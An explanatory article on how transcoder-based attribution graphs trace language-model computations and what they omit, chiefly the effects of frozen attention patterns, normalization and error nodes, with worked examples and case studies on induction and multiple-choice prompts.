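# What transcoder-based attribution graphs leave out: frozen attention patterns and error nodes

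## What is an attribution graph, and what does it hold fixed?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity, many of them interpretable as concepts such as "Michael Jordan" or "sport". Each arrow has a number for how much one piece raised or lowered another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can follow, use the graphs to form hypotheses about the steps inside a model. They then test the hypotheses by altering a part and watching the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in its present form. Anthropic published it in March 2025 with a companion study that applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

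A language model contains too many nonlinear steps for us to read an attribution graph directly from its weights. The method therefore rewrites the model, for one prompt at a time, so that every arrow in the graph is a linear effect. But the rewritten model takes as given where each attention head attended, and whatever the interpretable features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that have no inputs of their own.

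### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then modifies the vector at each position. Attribution graphs rest on the account of this process that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave for small models. The paper calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

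A typical layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on each position separately. It projects the stream onto a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back. Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

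$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The numbers $A_{i,j}$ are the attention pattern. Each one is the weight that sets how much the head reads from position $j$ at position $i$. The weights come from a separate calculation, in which the head computes an attention score, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, for each pair of positions. The softmax function then turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one.

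Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query-key (QK) circuit, given by the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit, given by $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the attended position and in what form it arrives. For example, when a head attends from the word "she" back to the name "Mary" and copies the fact that Mary is a doctor, the QK circuit selects "Mary" and the OV circuit copies "doctor".

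All of an attention head's nonlinearity is in the QK computation, which multiplies two residual vectors together and applies a softmax. Once the attention pattern is known, the rest of the head's computation is matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues used this in a thought experiment called freezing attention patterns, in which the model runs once to record every pattern, then runs again with the recorded patterns in place of new ones. In the attention-only models they studied, which have no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Freezing the patterns splits the study of a transformer into explaining its behaviour given the attention patterns, which is what an attribution graph does, and explaining the patterns themselves.

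### Transcoders

The MLPs remain nonlinear even when attention is frozen. Their neurons are also hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a vector inside the model as a small number of active "features", which are easier to interpret. But a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at only one place and doesn't simplify the MLP's computation. One feature's effect on another through an MLP still passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

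Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed to replace the MLP altogether. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its units active at any time. In its simplest, per-layer form it computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec},$$

where $h$ is the input to the MLP, $\hat{y}$ the predicted output, and $f$ a function that sets weak activations to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Its row of the encoder matrix is the direction in the stream to which the feature responds, and its column of the decoder matrix is the direction that the feature adds to the stream when active. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity,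 faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature still has its input at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there, the equations are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

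JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over layers. The sparsity loss penalizes each active feature in proportion to a saturating function of the product of its activation and the length of its decoder vectors, so the penalty increases little once a feature is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest versions averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively.

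The cross-layer design exists mainly to shorten the graphs. Models often amplify the same signal over many layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at every step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven consecutive features that all represent Copenhagen, where the CLT graph has only features from layer 1. The average path from input to output on this prompt is 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. The design is less faithful to the model, since a CLT's wiring differs from the model's own and hides any real back-and-forth between intermediate layers. It also takes more compute per feature. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor to train a CLT with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and over 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter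 version.

### The local replacement model

With a trained transcoder in hand, one can take out the MLPs and run the model on features instead. The result is a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT version picked the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had already removed the tokens that the original predicted with 80% confidence or more. Small reconstruction errors at one layer also disturb the inputs of the next, so they compound. To study the original rather than a rough copy of it, the method builds a *local* replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt:

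1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP inputs and outputs, its attention patterns, and its normalization denominators. (Before each layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's own size. That divisor depends on everything in the stream at once, which makes it another nonlinearity.)
2. Substitute transcoder features for the MLP at every layer.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values, as constants.
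4. At each layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, again as a constant.

On this prompt, every activation and every logit of the rewritten model now equals the original's exactly. This match depends on constants copied from one run, and a different prompt would need different ones. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Equal outputs also don't guarantee that the two models work by the same mechanism. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on.

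### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of this rewritten model. It has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and position, which hold the differences added in step 4.
- Output nodes, one for each likely next token.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Error nodes can therefore influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces the errors.

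The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the strength of the linear path from source to target. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, the decoder vectors are what it adds to the residual stream at each layer, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix $J$ combines every route a vector can take from the source's position and layer to the target's. At each layer, the vector either stays where it is in the residual stream, unchanged, or passes through an attention head to a later position, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. Because $J$ excludes MLP outputs, no route passes through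 another feature, so every edge is a direct effect. Indirect effects appear as chains of edges.

In a made-up example, a source feature on an earlier token has an activation of 3. One attention head attends from the target feature's position to that token with weight 0.8. After the head's OV matrix is applied, the source's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector, so the edge is 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. If a second feature at the target's position contributes 0.7 through the residual stream and an error node contributes −0.4, the target's preactivation (its value before the threshold is applied) is 1.2 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the target is active, and its activation is 1.5.

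That sum is the property for which the whole construction exists. Apart from any constant bias terms, the preactivation of every feature equals the total of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

with nothing left over. An analyst can ask what made a feature active and get a complete list of contributions, each with a size and a sign. The 0.8 in the example enters as a bare number, though. The edge records what information the head carried and how much of it arrived; why the head attended to that token rather than another is outside the graph.

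Software computes the weights of all edges into a target node with one backward pass through the model. It starts the pass with the target's encoder vector at the target's location and blocks gradients at the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning step therefore ranks nodes and edges by their total direct and indirect influence on the output, and by default keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of about 500. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so analysts label features by hand from the texts that activate them and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".

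### One prompt, followed through

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model assigns 65% probability to "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prediction has two main paths.

One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport". These activate features for sport in general and features that promote naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other path starts at the name. Features in early layers respond to "Michael", to the token pair "Michael Jordan" and to celebrities more broadly. They activate basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Some groups of features, including the one for "Michael Jordan", also have edges directly to the basketball logit, which means that attention heads carried their content to the final position with no other features in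 between.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this claim about mechanism by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect on the logit. The attention patterns stayed at their recorded values throughout, so the tests, like the graph, cover only what happens given those patterns.

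The graph explains this example well. It shows that the model combined "a sport is wanted" with "Jordan goes with basketball", and where in the prompt each part came from. This works partly because the attention involved is unremarkable. The final position has to receive information about the name and the word "sport", and the interesting question is what the features compute from it.

### Who builds these graphs

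Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed graphs for single prompts with essentially the same logic. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes, a pruning method that considers the whole graph, and an interactive viewer. For the first two months, the published graphs came from Anthropic's closed models. On May 29, 2025, the company released tools for making the graphs on open-weight models. Participants in its fellowship programme wrote the tools with the group Decode Research. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only "(partially)".

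The central tool is *circuit-tracer*, a Python library that builds an attribution graph from a model, a set of trained transcoders and one prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. Their worked example uses the Michael Jordan sentence on Gemma 2. They warn that the circuits, which are computed with attention patterns frozen, often miss features that matter for attention, and that a graph can fail to capture important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

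PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists ready-made transcoders for Llama 3.2, Qwen-3, Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Those for Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 are per-layer, while GPT-OSS has a CLT and the small Gemma 2 and Llama models have both kinds. People who do not write code can use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, which has hosted the interactive viewer since the May 2025 release. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a service that generates graphs on demand and hosts graphs that users upload. The research group EleutherAI has contributed a library for training CLTs on modest hardware. Neuronpedia lists it among its resources, along with a video course by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

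Much of the work with these tools now concerns open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders to study whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prepare a word before they reach it. When a prompt describes someone who handles financial records and stops at "is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant" that feed into features promoting "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely when it was "an" but had almost no effect when it was the more common "a". Hanna and Ameisen call the edge values in their graphs exact, provided one takes the model's attention patterns and normalization denominators as given.

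## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

An attention head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j$, where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $v_j = W_O W_V\, x_j$ is the value the head would copy from position $j$. Both the weights and the values depend on the residual stream, so a feature can influence the output by changing either one.

If a change to the stream alters both factors, the head's output changes by

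$$\Delta h_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, \Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{i,j}\, v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{i,j}\, \Delta v_j .$$

For small changes, the last sum is negligible and the other two are the terms of the product rule. Freezing the attention patterns sets every $\Delta A_{i,j}$ to zero, so an attribution graph includes the effect on values but omits the effect on attention weights, however large.

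The lost influence can come from features at several positions in the prompt. A feature at position $j$ can raise that position's attention score. A feature at position $i$, where the head writes its output, can change which positions score highly. Because the attention weights at $i$ sum to one, a feature at a third position can also reduce the weight on $j$ by raising its own position's score.

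Ameisen and colleagues found a probable case of this loss in one of their examples. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the attribution graph the word "National" has minimal influence on the output. They suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph does not cover.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

The features that set the weights do so through the attention scores, before the softmax. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score for positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in the stream at either position while the other stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to break a score into parts. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features,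 each with an activation $a$ and a direction $d$, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{i,j} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a_g\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{(terms with a bias or an error)},$$

where $f$ runs over the features at the query position $i$ and $g$ over those at the key position $j$. Suppose a query-side feature has activation 2, a key-side feature has activation 1.5, and their directions give 0.4 when multiplied through $W_{QK}$. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the score. Pairs with a negative product lower the score.

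There is no natural way to divide the 1.2 between the two features. Removing either the query-side or the key-side feature eliminates all of it, so crediting each feature with the effect of its removal gives a total of 2.4, twice the amount to be explained. Gradients have the same problem. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which one input of 3 feeds both the query (3 × 4) and the key (3 × 5). The score is 180, but the gradient multiplied by the input gives 360. They divide by two, but call this an oversimplification because a component may contribute much more to one side than to the other.

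Attributing the score to pairs of features avoids the double counting, but the number of terms grows quadratically. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had already identified this growth as the drawback of the approach.

Even a full explanation of an attention score does not explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. In models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, the score also depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream.

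### A feature with no edge

A made-up example shows how much a graph can omit. A head at the last token of a prompt can read from two positions with scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$ and 0.12. Only the value at the higher-scoring position affects the answer's logit, raising it by 1 per unit of weight, so the head contributes 0.88 to the logit.

Two features are active at that position. A "content" feature supplies the whole value and doesn't affect the score. A "match" feature supplies the whole score of 2 and adds nothing to the value. In the attribution graph, the content feature's edge to the logit is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, and the match feature's edge is 0.88 × 0 = 0.

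If the match feature is removed from the real model, both attention scores become 0 and both weights become 0.50, so the head's contribution falls from 0.88 to 0.50. More than two fifths of the contribution depended on a feature that isn't connected to the answer in the graph. If the match feature has no other route to the output, pruning will remove it before an analyst sees it.

The edges in this example still add up to exactly 0.88. The local replacement model guarantees an exact total, which holds here because the content feature's edge includes the recorded weight of 0.88 as a constant. So an exact total is not evidence that the graph contains every feature the target depended on.

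### Why unfreezing the gradient is not enough

The software that builds a graph blocks gradients at the attention patterns, and an obvious fix is to let them through. With two positions, the weight $p$ on one of them changes with its own score at the rate $p(1-p)$. In the example this is 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105, so the gradient estimate is that removing the match feature's score of 2 lowers the weight by 0.21. The weight actually falls by 0.38. The estimate is about half the right size, but it is much closer than the estimate of zero that results from blocking the gradients.

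The problem gets much worse when the head attends more sharply. Suppose two features each add 4 to one position's score, so that it leads the only other position by 8. That position's attention weight $p$ is then 0.9997, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0003. The answer's logit again rises by 1 per unit of weight.

| Removed from the score | Drop predicted by the gradient | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| One feature (lead falls to 4) | 0.001 | 0.018 |
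| Both features (lead falls to 0) | 0.003 | 0.50 |

The gradient is the slope of the softmax at the model's operating point, and at a lead of 8 the softmax is saturated, meaning its curve is almost flat. Analysts often most want to explain heads that attend almost entirely to one token, but the attention weights of those heads have almost no gradient. Removing the features one at a time in the real model also understates their influence, because each feature compensates for the loss of the other and the attention weight falls by only 0.018.

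The curve is also flat at the other end, where a head hardly attends to a position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive how far a score has to move before a low weight rises noticeably. The threshold is about $\log(1/\alpha)$ for a starting weight of $\alpha$, with the other scores unchanged. For example, the score has to increase by about 4.6 to raise a weight of 0.01 to one half, and an increase of 2 raises it only to 0.07.

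Researchers knew of the saturation problem before attribution graphs took their present form. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied attribution patching, a fast method for estimating how a model's output would change if one internal activation took the value it has on a different prompt. The estimate is the gradient times the difference between the two values. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method missed many components that mattered, especially queries and keys, and many of these misses involved large changes in attention weight. As a remedy, they recomputed the softmax with the substituted query or key and used the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

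In the example with the lead of 8, recomputing the softmax correctly gives an effect of 0.018 for either feature alone. But this method evaluates one substitution at a time, and the two effects sum to 0.035, while the joint effect is 0.50.

Edin and colleagues took up the joint effect directly. Let $g_j$ be the change in a logit $z$ per unit of attention weight at position $j$, and $A_j$ the weight there. The gradient with respect to the score at $j$ is

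$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k} A_k\, (g_j - g_k).$$

The sum is close to zero if all the other weights $A_k$ are tiny (saturation), or if the positions with substantial weight all have the same effect on the logit. Edin and colleagues illustrate the second case with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the score of either of the first two positions makes the softmax move its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output changes only if both are suppressed. They call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose to get discrete cases to plot.

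To correct for this, Edin and colleagues compute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights. A temperature of 2 reduces the lead from 8 to 4 and raises $p(1-p)$ from 0.0003 to 0.018. The estimate for removing both features is then at most 0.14, still far from 0.50. The full method, which combines this change with two others, averaged 2.13 on one faithfulness measure of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the best gradient method tested on all the same tasks. The two were about level on the benchmark's other measure. The method assumes that any perturbation disturbs all the interacting scores at once, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

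*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a curvature correction to the slope. The correction is the second-order term of a Taylor expansion and takes one more backward pass to compute. A variant divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. For the joint removal in the example, a single second-order step gives a predicted drop of 0.013, while five steps give 0.48, which is nearly right.

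Zhang and Wang also argue that repairing the softmax alone cannot be enough, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. Across three model families, the curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times a component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. These figures concern a component's effect on the model's final output, so they do not transfer directly to attribution graphs, where an edge often ends at a feature only a few layers away, with less of the network in between. In attribution graphs too, however, the corrections apply to each component on its own, and an analyst who also wants the joint effects needs a further term for every pair of components.

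### Which head carried the edge?

Even when the attention weights need no explanation, an edge doesn't show which heads connected the source to the target, because the graph records only the total over all paths. The matrix $J$ in the formula for an edge's weight adds up these paths, whether they go through a single head or a chain of heads. For example, a path through two heads with attention weights 0.8 and 0.5 has a factor of 0.4 from attention.

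A total can also mislead, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. If one head contributes +2.0 to an edge and another −1.5, the edge is 0.5 and looks minor, although both heads strongly affect the target. An edge usually involves many heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, describe single edges in attribution graphs as depending on dozens of attention components.

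Splitting the sum into its parts afterward takes a lot of computation. If each layer has 12 heads, a vector can pass through the layer in 13 ways, counting the residual stream. Six layers give 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, combinations, not counting the different intermediate token positions a chain of heads can pass through. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with the distance between the two features, and that cross-layer transcoders don't help. They solve this by placing additional features between the layers so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row.

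The missing identity of the head makes the missing explanation of its pattern harder to recover. Each head has its own QK circuit, so an analyst who wants to know why information moved from one token to another must first know which head's scores to expand. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share a behaviour between them, in which case the QK circuit of any single head could give a misleading picture.

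### Frozen normalization

Freezing the normalization denominators causes a similar but smaller problem, because every feature in the stream contributes to the divisor. If a stream consists of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4, its total length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the longer vector a length of 0.8. If the shorter vector is removed, the divisor falls to 4 and the longer vector's length after division rises to 1.0. A graph with frozen denominators keeps that length at 0.8 and has no edge for the shorter vector's effect on the longer one.

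Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this explains a pattern in their tests. When they perturbed features in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects often pointed in similar directions but differed widely in magnitude, and this gap grew over many layers.

Freezing the normalization denominator is better for some purposes. When a component is removed, normalization amplifies everything that is left, which masks what the component was doing. Edin and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant for this reason, and their attributions were more faithful in most tests when they did. They don't extend the argument to attention, and they write that earlier methods that stopped gradients at the attention weights discard "potentially crucial information".

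### The case for freezing

The main argument for frozen patterns is that they make attribution well defined. In a linear system, a source's contribution is the same whatever else is present, and the contributions sum to the total. Neither holds when the attention weights can change. In the example with the content and match features, removing the content feature lowers the head's contribution by 0.88 and removing the match feature lowers it by 0.38, which together exceed the head's original contribution of 0.88. With the two features that make up the lead of 8, removing either one first causes a drop of 0.018, and then removing the other causes a drop of 0.48. Averaging over the two orders would credit each feature with 0.25, but that is a convention the analyst has to choose, and fixed weights make the choice unnecessary.

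Freezing also keeps apart the two questions that Elhage and colleagues separated, so a researcher can explain the model's behaviour given its attention patterns first and the patterns themselves later. This division has also spread beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention probabilities as constants to keep the analysis tractable, and leaves explaining them to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

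This defence shows that the edges correctly answer a conditional question, and Hanna and Ameisen note that ignoring contributions to the frozen quantities is often useful in practice. But the defence doesn't show that the conditional question is the important one for a given prompt, and the match feature shows that a missing edge doesn't necessarily mean a lack of influence. The two questions are also not fully separate, because the same feature can contribute to both a value and an attention score. Its importance to the output then depends on both contributions, but the graph includes only the one that passed through the value.

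Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of an intervention's effect is lost when attention patterns are frozen. They took pairs of sentences, copied the whole residual stream at one position and layer from one sentence into the model's run on the other, and measured how far the output moved towards the first sentence's answer. They then repeated this with all later attention patterns frozen. Over 18,221 such sites in six models of up to 1 billion parameters, 90% of the summed effect remained, so for these tasks most of the information travelled through values. But many of the sentence pairs differ only in a word or two, such as a singular subject for a plural one, so there is little reason to expect heads to attend to different positions. The sum can also hide individual sites where the effect depends entirely on changes in attention.

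Freezing attention removed a quite different share, 39% of the summed effect, when they changed the stream along only one direction, which they had trained to push the output towards the other answer. The trained directions were not transcoder features, and the training rewarded large effects by any route. Still, analysts often test a graph by amplifying or suppressing a feature, which also changes the stream along a chosen direction. Such a change may act through attention weights even where the ordinary differences between two sentences do not.

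## In which tasks is the lost part the one that matters?

An average over thousands of sites can hide the prompts for which attention is crucial. Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies in which the attention patterns were not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which freezing the patterns left the graph "essentially useless", and described two of them, a repeated name and a multiple-choice question. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues revisited both prompts and added others. For each edge, they recorded how much each attention head contributed (the edge's "head loadings"), then split the attention scores of the important heads into contributions from pairs of features.

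Both groups worked at Anthropic and ran these prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The later graphs use sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoder features, so they are new graphs of the same prompts rather than the earlier graphs with the missing part added.

### Repeating a name

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Researchers call this behaviour induction: the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats whatever followed it. In small attention-only models, two heads in different layers are enough. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the later head uses this record to attend to "Sally" and copies the name.

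The original attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has strong direct edges from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the logit itself. These edges are correct, but they show only that the model wrote "Sally" because the prompt contained "Sally". A model that repeated the last name it had seen could produce the same edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that older methods had already explained how induction heads choose where to attend, so one could regard their graph as a step backwards on this task.

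Kamath and colleagues explained the two steps separately. For the later step, they found that a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The feature pairs behind these heads' scores suggest two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. For the earlier step, most of the edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning that the last token was "Aunt", and again nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. The scores in this step come mainly from "first name" features at the attending position and "title preceding name" features, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", at the attended position.

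To test the later step, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads used the features to compute attention scores, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

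The same intervention would have no effect in the local replacement model. The "name of aunt/uncle" features, in this role, are a real counterpart of the made-up "match" feature, which had no edge to the answer.

The experiment needed surprisingly many heads, roughly 3–10% of those in the model. Kamath and colleagues suspect a "hydra" effect, in which a head in a later layer starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they got the same result with fewer than half as many steered heads. This compensation differs from the self-repair that Edin and colleagues measured, where the softmax of one head moves weight between positions. Compensation between heads means that if switching off one head doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the head was doing nothing. Freezing is useful here in a way that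 it isn't in the graph, because it prevents the other heads from responding and so isolates the ones under test.

If a text contains several titles, the word "Sally" should get its mark from the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues left the contribution of positional information to future work, so how position affects this choice remains unexplained.

#### Several reasons to attend to the same token

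A variant of the prompt has an aunt with two names: "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". "Mary" features at the last token interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at "Sue". Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features at the last token interact with "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sue". The cross terms, such as "Mary" at the last token with "name of aunt/uncle" at "Sue", contribute little.

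The absence of cross terms rules out a simpler explanation. Suppose the two matches add 3 and 2 to the score, and arrange all four contributions in a table:

| | Token after "Mary" (at "Sue") | Name of aunt/uncle (at "Sue") |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (at the last token) | 3 | about 0 |
| Name of aunt/uncle (at the last token) | about 0 | 2 |

If the head used only one criterion, each entry would be a number for the row times a number for the column. The two cross terms would then have to multiply to 3 × 2 = 6, so they could not both be near zero. The table therefore has rank 2, which means the head applies at least two separate tests. These numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the real contributions. They add that even two tests are a drastic simplification. For example, a constant bias at the attending position also interacts with general name features,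 which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of context.

The match doesn't have to be literal either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines single attention heads of the same model on ordinary text and reports induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". One head matches rhymes, so at the word "gleam" it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. Its leading pair of features is an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies only the line break, exactly as in literal induction.

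A graph with frozen patterns would therefore contain the same kind of edge in both cases, from a line break to the prediction of a line break. The rhyme is the interesting part of the computation, but it affects only where the head attends.

### Choosing among listed answers

The multiple-choice prompt contains a question about what year World War II ended, the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the start of the reply, "Answer: (". The model completes it with "B".

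In the original graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", with further paths from the letter "B" itself and through features that promote saying "B". Nothing in it bears on how the model picked 1945 over the other two years. Ameisen and colleagues looked further by hand and found three features that seem to activate on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. On that basis they conjectured a mechanism with four steps, as Kamath and colleagues later summarized it:

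1. Information about the label "B" moves to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature is active on "1945".
3. A feature at the final position interacts with it, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the label from there.
4. The copied label leads later heads to attend to the letter "B".

The feature pairs support the main part of this account. Fairly few heads carry the relevant edges, and they attend to content that the model has marked as a correct answer. A constant bias gives them some tendency to do this in every context. A feature that Luger and colleagues label "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" strengthens the tendency when the context calls for such an answer.

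Kamath and colleagues then steered the "correct answer" features at the attended tokens. In one experiment they suppressed the features on the tokens of answer B. In two others they also injected the features into the tokens of a wrong answer, A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and they take this as validation of the mechanism.

These experiments test how the model chooses among the options, but not how it joins a year to its letter, which is the first step of the conjecture. Ameisen and colleagues mentioned another possibility, in which the model gives "B", "1945" and nearby tokens a shared tag, and the final position uses the tag to attend directly to "B". This tagging, known as binding, also works through attention scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, identified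 interpretable low-rank parts of the query-key space, some for binding and others for semantic categories. This is evidence that binding happens in QK circuits, but not that the model handles this prompt in the way Ameisen and colleagues described.

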